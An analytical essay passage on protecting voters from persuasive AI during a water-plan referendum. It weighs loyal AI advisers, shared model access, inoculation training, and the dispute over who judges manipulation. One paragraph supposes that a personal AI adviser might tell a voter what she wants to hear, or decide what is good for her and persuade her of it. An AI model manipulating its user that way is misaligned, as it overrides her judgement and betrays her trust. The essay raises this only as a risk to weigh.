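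### Strengthening the listener

A society could give each listener a capable AI adviser. Lawyers and trustees already have a legal duty of loyalty, which requires them to put their clients' interests first and avoid conflicts of interest. Suppliers of AI advisers could owe their users a similar duty. When the campaign sent a voter 37 claims, her adviser could point out that ten of them describe the same saving, find the 12 missing studies and summarise the strongest case against the plan. This would address both the selective evidence and the number of claims without restricting the campaign's speech.

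There is little direct evidence that a personal AI adviser would protect people from manipulation. Experiments on debate between AI systems suggest that a second system can help a judge reach the right answer, at least on questions that have one, but those systems were competing for the judge's verdict rather than acting on her behalf. The experiment on AI advisers gives more reason for concern, since people without feedback were poor at noticing a bad adviser. A voter might realise too late that her adviser was giving her bad advice.

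The proposal's main weakness is that the adviser might become the most effective persuader. It would know the voter's history, speak to her every day, and already have the attention that the campaign has to compete for. A duty of loyalty wouldn't settle how it should use this position. It might tell her what she wanted to hear if it served her wishes, while if it served her interests as it judged them, it might decide that she ought to support the plan and persuade her to do so.

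A legal duty of loyalty can't make an AI system loyal if its developer doesn't know how to train it to be. The online essay *Risks from AI persuasion* considers it highly likely that protection against manipulative systems will require progress in alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Giving the system a narrower role would reduce the danger. An AI adviser could check claims and search for missing evidence for a voter, but recommend a vote only if she asked for one. The adviser would still choose which missing evidence to show her, so she would have reason to use one from a supplier that doesn't also serve a political campaign seeking her vote. Auditors would also need to test whether the adviser treated both sides alike.

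Public or shared access to capable models would help people who can't afford an adviser, and campaigns that can't afford a persuader. Lovén considers four ways to provide it, and finds each insufficient by itself:

- Models that anyone can download and inspect allow independent checks, but training them still takes enormous computing power.
- Running models on local devices gives users more control over them, but somebody else has still trained the model.
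- Public computing cooperatives give access a democratic basis, but whoever writes the allocation rules becomes a gatekeeper.
- National systems, built and controlled from end to end, give a country political control, but a few favoured contractors may capture them.

Lovén thinks that combining these measures badly could be worse than doing nothing, because powerful actors adapt to whichever ones a government has adopted. For instance, a public cooperative that only hands out access to a company's closed model leaves its members dependent on that company. Lovén thinks that requiring the cooperative to use openly available models could avoid this.

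Shared access would give the other side a persuader too, though the first persuader could still give selected true arguments. If both sides had equal reach and independent suppliers, the opponents of the water plan would have a good chance of keeping their majority. But the voter would receive twice as many claims and might need an adviser to make sense of them.

The remaining proposal is to train people to recognise manipulation. This is often called inoculation, because people first see a weakened version of a misleading argument with an explanation of what is wrong with it. Sander van der Linden and colleagues tested this in the experiment about climate scientists mentioned earlier. A detailed warning beforehand preserved about two-thirds of the effect that the petition otherwise cancelled. So a warning can help people who later see the particular argument it describes.

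Gulf Times' *The threat of persuasive AI* argues that a society can't inoculate itself effectively against persuasive AI, because that would mean making each person immune. This standard is too high, since partial resistance could decide a close referendum, and a warned voter may warn her neighbours. A better objection to inoculation is that it trains people to spot techniques, and experiments by Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a persuader can do without most of them. A list of 37 honest reasons, for example, would contain none of the false urgency or appeals to guilt that people had learned to notice.

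Training could still teach people to look for selective evidence, such as by asking how many studies a campaign found and who paid for them. It would also need to include examples of strong, honest arguments, so that people didn't learn to distrust everything. Treating all persuasion as manipulation would protect them from the campaign, but it would also keep them from learning from anyone who knows more than they do.

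### Who decides what counts as manipulation

All but the simplest of these safeguards require someone to make judgements that the two sides will dispute. As McKenna argues, people can agree on the rules and still disagree about whether a campaign has followed them. He expects suspicion of the technology to grow each time people see others use it for ends they consider illegitimate. Rules meant to settle political disputes about AI would then be disputed too.

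Whoever enforces a rule against manipulation gains power over the debate, even if the rule is fair. Suppose the residents' system tells voters that the plan will cut their bills by 8%, and opponents complain that this is misleading because it ignores the cost of drought repairs. Whether the claim is misleading depends on how often droughts will come and how well the authority will handle them, which is much of what the referendum is about. A regulator that upholds the complaint has therefore publicly endorsed the opponents' forecast. If the regulator answers to a council that wants the plan to fail, it could investigate every optimistic claim and overlook the alarming ones.

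One reply is that societies already enforce rules about disputed facts. Courts decide whether a company defrauded its investors or a newspaper libelled a politician, although the parties seldom agree about what happened, and few people think this is a reason to legalise fraud. Independent judges, a high standard of proof and a right of appeal make such decisions tolerable to the losing side. But governments have a much greater stake in how people vote than in most fraud cases. Delay also does more harm to a campaign, because a court can compensate an investor years later, but a campaign that wins its appeal after a referendum has lost its chance to speak.

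Another reply is to prefer rules that officials can enforce without deciding who is right about the plan. An official can check a speed limit, a funding disclosure or a count of studies without forming a view on water policy. Such rules won't affect both sides equally. A limit on length, for instance, hurts the side whose case takes longer to explain, and a legislature might choose it for that reason. But the legislature can't easily adjust a fixed limit in the middle of a campaign to silence a particular argument.

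Where judgement is unavoidable, officials can test their fairness by reversing the sides. They could remove the names from a complaint, rewrite it so that the same technique supports the opposite conclusion, and give the two versions to separate panels. If the panels reach different verdicts, politics may be affecting the decision. Auditors could test suppliers similarly by asking a supplier's system to argue for and against the plan, then comparing how thorough the two arguments are. These tests won't resolve disagreements about the facts, since one version may be true and the other false, but they could reveal some favouritism.

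Spreading enforcement power makes it harder to abuse. The Future of Privacy Forum found that responsibility for enforcing the EU's ban on manipulation is scattered. This may weaken the ban, but it makes it difficult for any one government to use the ban against its critics across the continent.

McKenna's argument also applies in the absence of regulation. A supplier that decides what its assistant will argue for, or which political requests count as manipulative, is already judging disputed questions for millions of people, and those who disagree usually have nobody to appeal to. This weakens the assumption that regulation would introduce a power over debate where none existed, though it doesn't prove that a regulator would judge better.

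A regulator can limit the damage from a wrong ruling by choosing a milder penalty. If it bans the claim about an 8% saving and the claim turns out to be right, voters will have decided without a good argument for the plan. If it instead requires the campaign to add the opponents' estimate of repair costs, a wrong ruling means only that voters have one more sentence to read.
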